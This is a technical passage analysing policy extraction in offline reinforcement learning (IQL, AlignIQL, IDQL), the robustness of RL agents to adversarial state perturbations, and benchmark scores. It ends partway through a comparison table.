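The first equation means that $Q$ is the true value of $\pi$, and the second is policy-value consistency. IQL already fits $Q$ to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, so if the second equation holds at every $s'$, substituting it into the target gives the first. Consistency is therefore the only condition left to impose. If it holds everywhere and $Q$ fits its targets exactly, the policy's return from each state is $V(s)$.

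Many policies can meet the condition at once. In the four-action state ($Q$ = 0, 1, 2 and 4, each equally common in the data, $V = 3.25$ at $\tau = 0.9$) there are four probabilities and only two equations, one for the sum and one for the average. He and colleagues choose among the consistent policies by taking the one closest to the behaviour policy:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[f\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\Big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a|s) = 1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] = V(s),\;\; \pi(a|s)\ge 0.$$

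They call this the implicit policy-finding problem. The function $f$ sets the measure of distance, and $f(x) = \log x$ gives the KL divergence.

AWR maximises the average advantage within a limited distance of $\mu$, whereas the objective here has no term that favours a high $Q$. The policy improves on $\mu$ only because IQL has set $V$ above the average $Q$ under $\mu$, and the improvement equals that difference.

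The paper's objective also averages over the states that $\pi$ visits, which depend on $\pi$. The derivation by He and colleagues drops that dependence and so solves a separate problem in each state. A policy might do better on the original objective by avoiding states where consistency makes that objective worse.

Han and colleagues later worked on the same mismatch without requiring equality. Their method, PIQL, also estimates values over several steps instead of one, and they prove that its policy improves monotonically.

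### The solution is exponential, with a different multiplier in each state

With $f = \log$, attach a multiplier $\alpha$ to the sum of the probabilities and $\beta^*$ to the consistency condition. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + 1 + \alpha(s) + \beta^*(s)\,Q(s,a) = 0,$$

and so, with the constant 1 absorbed into $\alpha$,

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \mu(a|s)\,\exp\big(-\alpha(s) - \beta^*(s)\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

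This $\beta^*$ is a multiplier with the opposite sign to AWR's $\beta$, so a negative $\beta^*$ favours actions with a high $Q$. The other multiplier, $\alpha$, only makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The sign of $\beta^*$ depends on where $V$ lies. At $\beta^* = 0$ the policy is $\mu$ and its average $Q$ is $\mu$'s average. As $\beta^*$ changes, the average moves at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta^*}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] = -\mathrm{Var}_\pi(Q),$$

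which is negative whenever the actions differ in value. Raising the average above $\mu$'s therefore takes a negative $\beta^*$. An expectile with $\tau$ above 0.5 always lies above the mean of actions that differ in value, so exact expectile values lead to exponential weights of the AWR kind. In the example $\beta^*$ is about $-0.71$, which is the matching $\beta$ from the previous section with its sign reversed.

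If learning errors put $V$ below $\mu$'s average, the multiplier $\beta^*$ becomes positive. If the network had learned $V = 1$ in the four-action state, $\beta^*$ would be about $+0.42$ and the policy would take the worst action 44 percent of the time. He and colleagues describe a positive multiplier as a reason to be more conservative and choose actions with lower $Q$. This restores consistency, but by making the policy as bad as the mistaken $V$. They report that the multipliers they learned were negative in most environments, especially the locomotion tasks.

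The choice of $f$ matters too. These three policies all have an average $Q$ of exactly 3.25:

| Policy | $Q=0$ | $Q=1$ | $Q=2$ | $Q=4$ | KL divergence from $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile weights (IDQL's implicit policy) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 75.0% | 0.55 |
| Closest to $\mu$ by KL divergence | 4.1% | 8.3% | 16.9% | 70.7% | 0.50 |
| Closest to $\mu$ by chi-squared divergence | 0% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 66.1% | 0.57 |

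The last row uses $f(x) = x - 1$, the measure behind sparse Q-learning, which He and colleagues leave to future work. IDQL's policy meets the condition but is not the closest to the data under either measure.

The multiplier also adjusts when $V$ is wrong, which IDQL's weights cannot do. If the network has learned 3 instead of 3.25, $\beta^*$ moves to about $-0.57$ and the average becomes 3. He and colleagues conclude that their result covers any value function and any value loss. But this holds only if $V$ lies between the lowest and highest $Q$ among $\mu$'s actions, a restriction they don't mention. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so if the network has learned $V = 4.2$ in this state, no policy is consistent.

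He et al. say the theorem explains why IQL can use AWR. It does explain the exponential form, but it gives less support to AWR's constant $\beta$, which cannot keep every state consistent. They justify the constant by arguing that only the sign of $\beta^*$ affects the action. That is true if the agent always takes the action with the largest weight, but not if it samples actions or if the weights are used to train a policy network.

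### Learning the multipliers

No formula gives $\alpha$ and $\beta^*$ directly. AlignIQL-hard, the algorithm that enforces the condition strictly, trains two additional networks to predict them from the state. Both networks maximise

$$L_M = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\exp(-\alpha(s) - \beta^*(s)Q(s,a) - 1)\big] - \alpha(s) - \beta^*(s)V(s),$$

where the 1 is written out again. The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero when the probabilities sum to 1, and the derivative with respect to $\beta^*$ is zero when the average $Q$ equals $V$, so the maximum satisfies both conditions. The average over $\mu$ is an average over recorded actions, which means that training the multipliers requires no model of $\mu$ and no unseen actions.

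The exponential in $L_M$ makes training unstable, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They clip the multiplier networks' gradients and train these networks at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Errors also accumulate because $\beta^*$ is learned from estimates of $Q$ and $V$. In a state where the learned $V$ exceeds every recorded $Q$, $L_M$ has no maximum, and training would keep pushing $\beta^*$ towards minus infinity, which gradient clipping slows but doesn't prevent.

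At decision time the agent samples candidates from a diffusion model, as in IDQL, but weights them by $\exp(-\beta^*(s)Q)$.

### Replacing the condition with a penalty

He and colleagues' simpler algorithm, which they call AlignIQL, needs no multiplier networks. It drops the consistency condition and adds a penalty on the squared advantage:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + \eta\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

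The probabilities still have to sum to 1. With $V$ held fixed, the derivative is now

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + 1 + \alpha(s) + \eta A(s,a)^2 = 0,$$

which gives squared-advantage weighting:

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \mu(a|s)\,\exp\big(-\eta\,A(s,a)^2\big).$$

The paper's theorem omits the factor $\mu$, but the proof includes it, and the algorithm supplies it by sampling candidates from the model of $\mu$. Doubling all rewards has the effect of quadrupling $\eta$, whereas with exponential weights it has the effect of doubling $\beta$.

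For $\eta = 1$ in the example, the squared advantages are 10.56, 5.06, 1.56 and 0.56, and the weights are about 0.00003, 0.006, 0.21 and 0.57. Dividing by their sum gives the third row of this table:

| $\eta$ | $Q=0$ | $Q=1$ | $Q=2$ | $Q=4$ | Mean $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 6.1% | 35.3% | 58.2% | 3.09 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 26.7% | 72.5% | 3.44 |
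| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.3% | 3.91 |

Consistency would require a mean of 3.25. The policy at $\eta = 1$ overshoots, and a value of about 0.67 would hit the target. With most penalties, a larger coefficient enforces the underlying condition more strictly. Here the policy moves further from the condition as $\eta$ grows beyond 0.67, because the penalty measures something other than inconsistency:

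$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(Q-V)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] - V\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\pi(Q).$$

Only the first term measures how far the policy is from consistency. The variance term penalises any policy that mixes actions of different value, and a consistent policy usually has to mix them. The consistent policy closest to $\mu$ by KL divergence has an average squared advantage of 1.51. Always taking the best action lowers this to 0.56, even though that policy is inconsistent. Penalising the first term alone would again give exponential weights, proportional to $\exp(2\eta(V - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q])\,Q)$, and the resulting policy would approach the consistent one as $\eta$ grew.

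The problem He and colleagues state also differs from the algorithm they run. Their soft problem minimises over both $V$ and $\pi$. The best $V$ for a given policy is that policy's own average $Q$, so the penalty shrinks to the variance of $Q$ and no longer ties the policy to the expectile. In the example with $\eta = 1$, the objective is then lowest near $V = 1$, with a policy that takes the action worth 1 about 58 percent of the time and the best action almost never. The algorithm avoids this outcome by keeping the $V$ that IQL learned, so squared-advantage weighting is best understood as the solution for a fixed $V$.

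### Why closeness to V can favour good actions

Looking for actions whose advantage is near zero makes sense because a high expectile puts $V$ near the top of the recorded values. Most recorded actions therefore lie below $V$, and among those, a smaller distance to $V$ means a higher $Q$. The logarithm of the squared-advantage weight changes with $Q$ at the rate $-2\eta A$, so below $V$ the weight acts like an exponential one whose $\beta$ grows with the distance from $V$. This is why the worst action in the example gets 0.003 percent of the probability at $\eta = 1$, compared with 1.5 percent under exponential weights with $\beta = 1$.

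Above $V$ the slope reverses, and better actions get less weight. An action with an advantage of $+2$ gets the same weight as one with $-2$. This can be useful when the high $Q$ is an error. Suppose the diffusion model proposes a fifth action, unlike any in the data, with an overestimated $Q$ of 9. IQL fitted $V$ only to recorded actions, so $V$ stays at 3.25. With exponential weighting at $\beta = 1$, the new action gets about 148 times the weight of the action worth 4, while with squared weighting at $\eta = 1$ it gets practically none. He et al. say exponential weights can fail on hard tasks for this reason. But squared weighting would also give practically no weight to an action truly worth 9, since the weight depends only on $Q$ and $V$.

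These results depend on $\tau$. In the example, the best action has the $Q$ closest to $V$ only if $V$ exceeds 3, which requires $\tau$ above about 0.86. With $\tau = 0.7$, $V$ is 2.31, and the squared weights at $\eta = 1$ give the four actions probabilities of 0.4, 15.6, 79.0 and 5.0 percent. The policy takes the best action less often than $\mu$ does. Its mean $Q$ is 1.94, barely above $\mu$'s 1.75 and well below the 2.31 that consistency requires.

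### Negative eta

He and colleagues also allow $\eta$ to be negative. The formula as written then favours actions whose values are far from $V$, whether above or below it. With $\eta = -1$ in the example, the policy takes the worst action 99.6 percent of the time, because that action has the largest squared advantage.

They avoid this by an assumption. A large squared advantage can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so they suppose that sampled actions are equally likely to have positive and negative advantages, and they choose the positive side. For negative $\eta$ they then use the weight

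$$w(s,a) = \exp\big(|\eta|\,A(s,a)\big),$$

which is AWR's weight with $\beta = |\eta|$.

The assumption fits poorly with expectile values. At $\tau = 0.9$, the total amount by which actions fall short of $V$ must be nine times the total amount by which others exceed it, and in the example only one action in four has a positive advantage. Even if the assumption held, it would not turn $A^2$ into $A$. He et al. say the resulting match with AWR demonstrates a connection between the two kinds of weighting, but the match follows from their choice of weight. The multiplier argument from the strict version of the problem better explains exponential weights.

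### Does the penalty approximate the condition?

One proposition in the paper is meant to connect the soft problem to the strict one. Let $\pi^*$ be the solution of the strict problem. The proposition states that $\pi^*$, together with its $V$, is also a strict local minimum of the soft problem for every $\eta$ that satisfies

$$\eta\,(h^* - k^*) < 0.$$

Here $h^*$ is the average of $(Q-V)^2$ under $\pi^*$, and $k^*$ is the infimum of the same average over other consistent policies close to $\pi^*$.

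He and colleagues do not say which signs of $\eta$ can satisfy this inequality, but the definitions imply that no positive $\eta$ can. The average of $(Q-V)^2$ changes continuously with the policy, so as consistent policies approach $\pi^*$, their averages approach $h^*$. The infimum $k^*$ therefore cannot exceed $h^*$, and $h^* - k^*$ is zero or positive. (If $\pi^*$ is the only consistent policy, $k^*$ is undefined because there are no other policies to compare.) The algorithm uses squared weights only when $\eta$ is positive, so the proposition does not support using them.

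The four-action state shows directly that the conclusion can be false, which failing a sufficient condition does not show by itself. The starting policy is the consistent policy closest to $\mu$ by KL divergence. The new policy is a mixture of 90 percent the starting policy and 10 percent a second policy, which takes the action worth 4 with probability 62.5 percent and the action worth 2 otherwise. The second policy also has a mean $Q$ of 3.25, so the mixture stays consistent. The KL divergence rises by 0.002, while the average squared advantage falls from 1.51 to 1.45. With $\eta = 1$ the soft objective falls from 2.01 to 1.96, so the starting policy is not a minimum. Mixing in less of the second policy also lowers the objective, because the KL term grows with the square of the mixing weight while the penalty falls in proportion to the weight.

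When $\eta$ is negative, a small step in the opposite direction raises the average squared advantage and so lowers the objective. In this state, then, the consistent policy is not a local minimum of the soft problem for any nonzero $\eta$. The proof mistakenly keeps the infimum when it multiplies by $\eta$, although multiplying by a negative number turns an infimum into a supremum. The proposition itself is false as stated, because the four-action state is a counterexample.

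A narrower case for the squared weight remains. It is the exact solution of a problem that penalises distance from $V$, and its mean $Q$ may happen to be close to $V$, as it is at $\tau = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. Experiments must determine whether it performs well.

### Greedy choice keeps only the sign of eta

AlignIQL applies its weights at decision time, and then it doesn't draw a candidate at random. It takes the one with the largest weight. For positive $\eta$,

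$$\exp(-\eta A_i^2) > \exp(-\eta A_j^2) \iff |Q_i - V| < |Q_j - V|,$$

so the agent takes the candidate whose $Q$ is closest to $V$, whether $\eta$ is 0.1 or 10. For negative $\eta$ it takes the candidate with the highest $Q$. The parameter has become a switch between two rules, and no setting lies between them. AlignIQL-hard reduces to a switch as well, with the learned sign of $\beta^*$ in each state deciding between the highest and the lowest $Q$.

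The two rules often agree, and in the example at $\tau = 0.9$ both choose the action with a $Q$ of 4. They differ when one candidate's $Q$ is so far above $V$ that another's is closer to $V$, as with the fifth action, whose $Q$ is 9.

Greedy choice also changes the effect of the number of candidates $N$. As $N$ grows, the highest $Q$ among the candidates, including any overestimation, keeps rising, but the smallest distance to $V$ shrinks towards zero if $\mu$'s actions cover a continuous range of $Q$ values on both sides of $V$. The agent then takes a nearly consistent action, with $Q$ almost equal to $V$. This does not happen with only a few discrete actions. In the four-action state, both rules give an average $Q$ of 4.

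He and colleagues interpret the sign of $\eta$ as showing which policy the learned values evaluate in a given task. But their theory gives no way to work out the sign in advance, and they tried both values for their main results. They chose $\eta = -1$ for all nine locomotion datasets and two of the six AntMaze datasets, and $\eta = 1$ for the other four. AlignIQL therefore chose actions by the highest $Q$ in eleven of the fifteen cases, without using the squared advantage. The low $\tau$ of 0.7 may explain the choice of $\eta$ on the locomotion tasks, since it puts $V$ further below the value of the best actions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they also used $\tau = 0.7$ on the Adroit hand tasks, with $\eta = 1$.

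## Theory: how a false state changes the chosen action

A false observation harms an agent only by changing its action, because the environment still transitions from the true state. The return an agent can lose to a perturbation therefore depends on how far the perturbation can shift the policy's action and how bad the new action is in the true state.

### The bound on lost return

The 2020 bound of Zhang and colleagues uses the total variation distance between two action distributions,

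$$D_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|,$$

which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they share no action. Let $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the worst adversary $\nu$ chooses each observation from the allowed set $B(s)$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward for one step. The theorem states that

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\big\} \le C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad C = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

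An agent that follows $\pi$ but observes $\nu(s)$ acts exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. The proof therefore treats the loss as the difference in performance between two policies in the same environment, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had already bounded in *Constrained Policy Optimization*.

A shorter route starts from the identity behind advantage-weighted regression, that the difference in return is the sum of the advantages collected along the way. Here it reads

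$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[V_\pi(s) - \sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\,Q_\pi(s,a)\Big],$$

where $d$ is the attacked agent's discounted count of visits to each state. The bracket is the loss from one wrong choice, measured with the true state's values. It is at most the total variation distance times the gap between the highest and lowest $Q$, and that gap is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the two gives a constant of

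$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is slightly larger than $C$, at 20,000 instead of 19,802 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$. The difference arises because Achiam and colleagues divide the first term in their theorem by $1-\gamma$, and the 2020 proof does not. The published constant is slightly too small. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 per step forever from that step on. If it never errs on true observations but errs with probability 0.00001 on false ones, it loses 0.1998, which is more than the published bound of 0.1980. The correction matters little in practice and doesn't change the form of the bound.

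### Why the bound is loose

The same example shows that the corrected constant can't be improved in general. But only an extreme task reaches it, one where a single mistake is irreversible and causes the maximum loss on every later step, whereas a walking robot can often recover from a stumble.

The bound is almost useless for ordinary tasks. The best and worst possible returns differ by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no policy can lose more than that, and the bound is tighter than this limit only when the total variation distance is below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a false state would have to shift less than 1 percent of the action probability for the bound to be informative.

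Taking the maximum over all states makes the bound worse, because one state where the policy is erratic sets it for every other state, even if the agent never goes there. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the largest shift separately for each state, which still shows where the policy is fragile. The distance also ignores the value of actions, so moving probability between two equally good actions counts as much as moving the same amount from the best action to the worst.

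Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an adversary may show the agent any state. The optimal policy is worth 100 from every state without an attack and 0 with one, so it loses 100, while the bound allows a loss of about 20,000. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state is worth 50 with or without the attack, because its action distribution never changes. The bound correctly gives a loss of zero for this policy, but that does not make the policy good, since without an attack it is worth half as much as the optimal one.

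Some papers call bounds of this family "tight" in a weaker sense. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the word because its bound on safety violations falls to zero when there is no attack or the policy is constant, which doesn't show how close the bound is at realistic attack sizes. Unlike the 2020 bound, the paper's one-step bound includes a term for how near the agent is to an unsafe state, so the same shift in actions adds less to the bound when the agent is farther from unsafe states.

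*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies a lower bound on the expected utility of the agent's total reward under bounded perturbations.

The bound is still useful for deciding what to measure, and it motivated the penalties used to train smooth policies. The exact identity is better for comparing extraction methods because it shows that the relevant quantity in each state is the true mean $Q$ of the actions chosen on the false observation. The sensitivity formulas and worked examples in the rest of this section are this reference's own calculations, not results from the cited papers.

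### Training-time weights act through the fitted function

An agent trained with advantage-weighted regression acts without $Q$ and $V$, so a false state $\hat s$ enters only its policy network. This rules out errors from evaluating the value networks at $\hat s$, but it also means they can't be used to reject a bad action.

For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread $\sigma$, the total variation distance depends only on how far the mean moves. If it moves by $d$, the distance is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For small $d$ this is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. (Zhang and colleagues give twice that, because their calculation leaves out the factor of one half in the definition.)

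*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) carries the 2020 bound over to Gaussian policies whose network is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output moves at most $L$ times as far as its input. The standard inequality between total variation and KL divergence then gives

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big) \le \frac{L\,\|\hat s - s\|_2}{2\sigma}.$$

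Walker2d has 17 state coordinates. If each can shift by 0.05, the whole state can move by 0.21. Even for a fairly smooth policy, with $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 0.21, about twenty times the level at which the bound on return stops being informative.

The weights influence $L$, because they determine the function that the network has to fit. Suppose the state is a single number $x$, and the data contain two torques in equal proportion: +1, which is worth $x$, and −1, which is worth $-x$. The best torque changes sign at $x=0$. With exponential weights the fitted mean is

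$$m(x) = \tanh(\beta x),$$

whose slope at $x = 0$ is exactly $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy more decisive and, near the point where the best action changes, more sensitive to a false state in the same proportion.

The other weights depend on $V$, which is $0.8|x|$ at $\tau = 0.9$. Expectile weights give a mean torque of +0.8 for positive $x$ and −0.8 for negative $x$, with a jump at zero that a real network would smooth out. Squared-advantage weights give a mean of $\operatorname{sign}(x)\tanh(1.6\,\eta x^2)$, which has zero slope at $x = 0$. If the true state is 0.05 and the agent observes −0.05, the mean torque shifts by 0.92 under exponential weights with $\beta = 10$, by 1.6 under expectile weights, and by less than 0.01 under squared-advantage weights with $\eta = 1$.

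This advantage of squared weights matters little, because choosing the wrong torque at $x = 0.05$ loses only 0.1 in value. Farther from $x = 0$, where the wrong torque loses more, the squared policy becomes the steeper one. Its largest slope is 1.4, at $x \approx 0.57$, compared with 1 for exponential weights with $\beta = 1$.

Designers can check a fitted policy network directly with convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit with a simpler region that contains it and so gives a guaranteed limit on how far the output can move. Zhang and colleagues used this method in 2020. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes it and derives new robustness bounds for the same setting. For an agent that weights candidate actions at decision time, the check would have to cover several denoising steps, $Q$, sometimes $V$, and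 the final choice among candidates.

### Decision-time weights depend on three networks

When the agent weights candidate actions as it acts, the false state reaches the behaviour model, $Q$ and $V$ at once. The probability of an action becomes

$$\pi(a|\hat s) = \frac{\mu_\phi(a|\hat s)\,w(\hat s,a)}{Z(\hat s)}.$$

Weighting cannot select an action that the behaviour model does not generate. In the four-action state ($Q$ = 0, 1, 2 and 4, each equally common, $V = 3.25$), suppose the model no longer generates the action worth 4 when it receives $\hat s$. The mean $Q$ of the chosen action then cannot exceed 2 under any weighting.

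To isolate the weights, assume that $\mu_\phi$ stays the same and that every advantage shifts by at most $\delta$. Under exponential weighting, each $\log w = \beta A$ changes by at most $\beta\delta$. The normaliser $Z$ is an average of the weights, so $\log Z$ also changes by at most $\beta\delta$. Therefore

$$\big|\log\pi(a|\hat s) - \log\pi(a|s)\big| \le 2\beta\delta.$$

The two parts add up fully when a rare action gains $\delta$ and all the others lose $\delta$. The total variation distance is at most $\tanh(\beta\delta/2)$. At $\beta = 3$, keeping this bound below 1 percent requires a $\delta$ under 0.007, which is a very small error for a network that has just received a false state.

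The formula overstates the effect of errors shared by all actions. Because $V$ cancels, only errors that differ between actions change the exponential policy. For example, if the false state lowers $Q$ by 5 for every action, the policy stays the same.

With squared-advantage weighting, sensitivity depends on the action's advantage. The logarithm of the weight changes with $A$ at the rate $-2\eta A$, compared with a constant $\beta$ for exponential weights, so a small error in $A$ causes little relative change in the weight near $A = 0$ and a large one far from it. With $\beta = \eta = 1$, the two rules are equally sensitive at $|A| = 0.5$. The high sensitivity at large negative advantages has less effect than the formula suggests, because those actions start with almost no probability. For example, raising the worst action's $Q$ by 0.1 nearly doubles its probability, but only from 0.003 to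 0.006 percent.

Expectile weights depend only on the sign of $A$, so an error changes an action's weight only if it moves that action's advantage across zero. At $\tau = 0.9$, the weight then changes by a factor of nine, regardless of the size of the error.

These formulas don't help with greedy choice, which both IDQL and AlignIQL use in practice. Greedy choice behaves like an infinite $\beta$ or $\eta$. For a fixed set of candidates, the total variation distance is 0 if the agent's action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Whether it changes depends on the margin between the top two candidates. In the four-action state, choosing the highest $Q$ is safe if every $Q$ is off by less than 1, because the best two actions are 2 apart. Choosing the $Q$ closest to $V$ is safe only if every advantage is off by less than 0.25, because those two actions are 0.75 and 1.25 from $V$.

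### When the agent overestimates a bad action

A false state can cause the same error as in the previous section, where the fifth action's $Q$ was overestimated at 9 while $V$ stayed at 3.25. Suppose this action is really worth 0 and the behaviour model proposes all five actions equally often.

With exponential weights at $\beta = 1$, the agent takes the worthless action 99 percent of the time, and its true mean $Q$ drops to 0.03. With squared weights at $\eta = 1$, it almost never takes that action, and its true mean $Q$ stays at 3.44.

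Squared weighting protects only against large overestimates. If the agent reads the fifth action's value as 3.5, the action's apparent advantage is 0.25, which squared weighting treats as nearly ideal. The action then gets a probability of 54 percent, compared with 34 percent under exponential weighting. In this example, squared weighting gives the fifth action a higher probability than exponential weighting does whenever the agent reads its value as between about 1.6 and 3.9.

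Under greedy choice, an agent that takes the highest $Q$ wrongly chooses the fifth action when it reads that action's value as more than 4, while an agent that takes the $Q$ closest to $V$ does so when the reading is between 2.5 and 4. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether false states tend to produce large or moderate overestimates.

### When the agent misreads V

In the four-action example, if the agent reads $V$ as 2 instead of 3.25 but every $Q$ is correct, the exponential policy doesn't change. The squared advantages, however, become 4, 1, 0 and 4, and the probabilities at $\eta = 1$ become 1.3, 26.2, 71.2 and 1.3 percent. The agent now prefers the action worth 2 and almost never chooses the best one. Its mean $Q$ falls from 3.44 to 1.74, just below the 1.75 that the behaviour policy achieves without weighting.

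Expanding the square shows what happened. If the agent reads $V$ as $V + v$,

$$\exp\big(-\eta(Q - V - v)^2\big) \propto \exp\big(-\eta A^2\big)\,\exp\big(2\eta v\,Q\big),$$

where the omitted factor is the same for every action. Misreading $V$ is therefore equivalent to adding an exponential weight with $\beta = 2\eta v$. When $V$ is too high, this extra weight favours good actions, and the policy becomes greedier. When $V$ is too low, $v$ is negative and the extra weight favours bad ones. Here it is $\exp(-2.5\,Q)$.

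Greedy choice strengthens this dependence, because with many varied candidates the chosen action's $Q$ almost equals the $V$ the agent reads. Each unit by which $V$ is too low then lowers the chosen action's $Q$ in that state by about one unit, until $V$ falls below the worst candidate's $Q$.

Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO by searching for the $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$, since PPO learns no $Q$. On Walker2d this lowered the return only from 4620 to 4589, while their Robust Sarsa attack lowered it to 914. They explain that the search is weak because $V(\hat s)$ is the value of being in the false state, not of taking the resulting action in the true one. An agent that uses squared weights at decision time does use $V(\hat s)$ to select its action, so the same search could hurt it if $V$ falls by more than the $Q$ values do.

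The table lists the true mean $Q$ in these cases, along with expectile weighting. In the last row, the agent misreads both the fifth action and $V$.

| What the agent reads | Exponential, $\beta=1$ | Squared, $\eta=1$ | Expectile, $\tau=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, all correct | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.25 |
| $V$ as 2 | 3.59 | 1.74 | 2.75 |
| $V$ as 6 | 3.59 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| Fifth action correctly as 0 | 3.54 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
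| Fifth action as 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| Fifth action as 9 | 0.03 | 3.44 | 1.86 |
| Fifth action as 9 and $V$ as 6.77 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Expectile weighting limits the damage from the overestimated action, but it fails when $V$ is so high that every action's value is below it. All actions then get the same weight, so the agent only imitates the data.

### When Q and V are wrong together

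The squared rule resisted the action whose value was misread as 9 only because $V$ stayed at 3.25. But at decision time $Q$ and $V$ both receive $\hat s$, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

If a false state closely resembles a real state in the data where the five actions really are worth 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, IQL will have learned the expectile of those values there, 6.77. The action misread as 9 is now the closest to $V$, and squared weighting gives it 94 percent of the probability. The true mean $Q$ falls to 0.25 (last row of the table). $Q$ and $V$ are both accurate for the state the agent observes, and the weights are right for it, so no function of $Q(\hat s,a)$ and $V(\hat s)$ can show that the agent is in a different state.

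Squared weighting should therefore help most when $\hat s$ is unlike anything in the data, so that $Q$ produces isolated extreme values while $V$ stays moderate. Random noise may produce such states, but a deliberate attacker could avoid them by choosing a plausible false state, if one lies within the allowed distance.

### Predictions to test

If an agent always takes the candidate with the highest $Q$, feeding a false state to $V$ alone cannot change its actions, and this should hold exactly in any experiment. AlignIQL follows the same rule with the negative $\eta$ that He and colleagues used for locomotion, so comparing its robustness with IDQL's on those tasks, with the same networks and candidates, would test the same rule twice.

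When $\eta$ is positive, the rules do differ, but theory predicts the direction of the difference only once the errors are known. The direction depends on how much the false state changes $Q$ for each candidate action, how much $V$ changes with it, and whether the behaviour model still proposes good actions. These effects do not follow from the weighting formula because they depend on the trained networks, the task and the type of perturbation. A researcher could separate them by giving the false state to one network at a time and the true state to the others.

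It is also theoretically unclear whether training-time or decision-time weighting is more robust. Training-time weighting produces a policy network, a single function that a designer can smooth or check, but nothing evaluates its output before the agent acts. A decision-time agent first evaluates its candidate actions with $Q$, which helps if $Q$ is less affected by false observations than the behaviour model is, and hurts otherwise.

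## Experiments with true states: what a change of extraction method does

Most published comparisons of extraction methods also change the type of policy network, the number of candidate actions or the amount of tuning.

### From a Gaussian policy to sampled candidates

The largest reported gain comes from replacing IQL's Gaussian policy with a diffusion model. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues kept the design of IQL's value networks, sampled candidate actions from the diffusion model, and took the one with the highest $Q$. Their method, IDQL, scored a total of 474.6 on the six AntMaze datasets and 739.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 378.0 and 692.4 for IQL.

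Part of such a gap can come from tuning, so the IDQL paper also reports reruns of both methods with only $\tau$ tuned, once for each group of tasks. On AntMaze, IQL totalled 368.4 and IDQL 439.3, and about 45 of those 71 points come from the two datasets with the largest maze. On locomotion, the totals were 629.5 and 711.6, but two Hopper datasets account for 72 of the 82 points. On one of them, medium-replay, IQL scored 42.5 in the rerun, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had reported 94.7. The locomotion gap therefore reflects IQL's sensitivity to its settings as much as the change in extraction method.

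IDQL models the actions more flexibly than IQL and also uses $Q$ to choose among sampled actions at decision time. To separate the effects of these two changes, the group trained the diffusion model with AWR's exponential weights. When the agent took one sample from this weighted model, it usually scored below IDQL. The group also tried drawing 64 samples from it and taking the one with the highest $Q$, and concluded that the weights gave no benefit and added another parameter to tune. In these tests, most of the benefit came from choosing among candidates.

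Greedy choice also outscored the implicit policy in these experiments, which compared values learned with three losses. With greedy choice, expectile and quantile values both worked well. Values learned with the exponential (linex) loss, which in theory suit AWR, were unstable and scored lower.

The greedy policy generally violates policy-value consistency, yet it outperformed the policies that satisfy it. This casts some doubt on the idea that a policy should match its values.

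### AlignIQL's benchmark scores

He and colleagues nevertheless built AlignIQL around consistency, and the first version of their paper reports higher AntMaze scores for AlignIQL than for IDQL. They averaged the final evaluation over 10 random seeds and reran IDQL's official code on the same hardware. They copied the scores for IQL and the other baselines from the original papers. The table adds the scores that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues published for IDQL, which He and colleagues left out.

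| Dataset | Sign of $\eta$ | AlignIQL | IDQL, rerun | IDQL, as published | IQL, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze umaze | + | 94.8 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 87.5 |
| AntMaze umaze-diverse | + | 82.4 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 62.2 |
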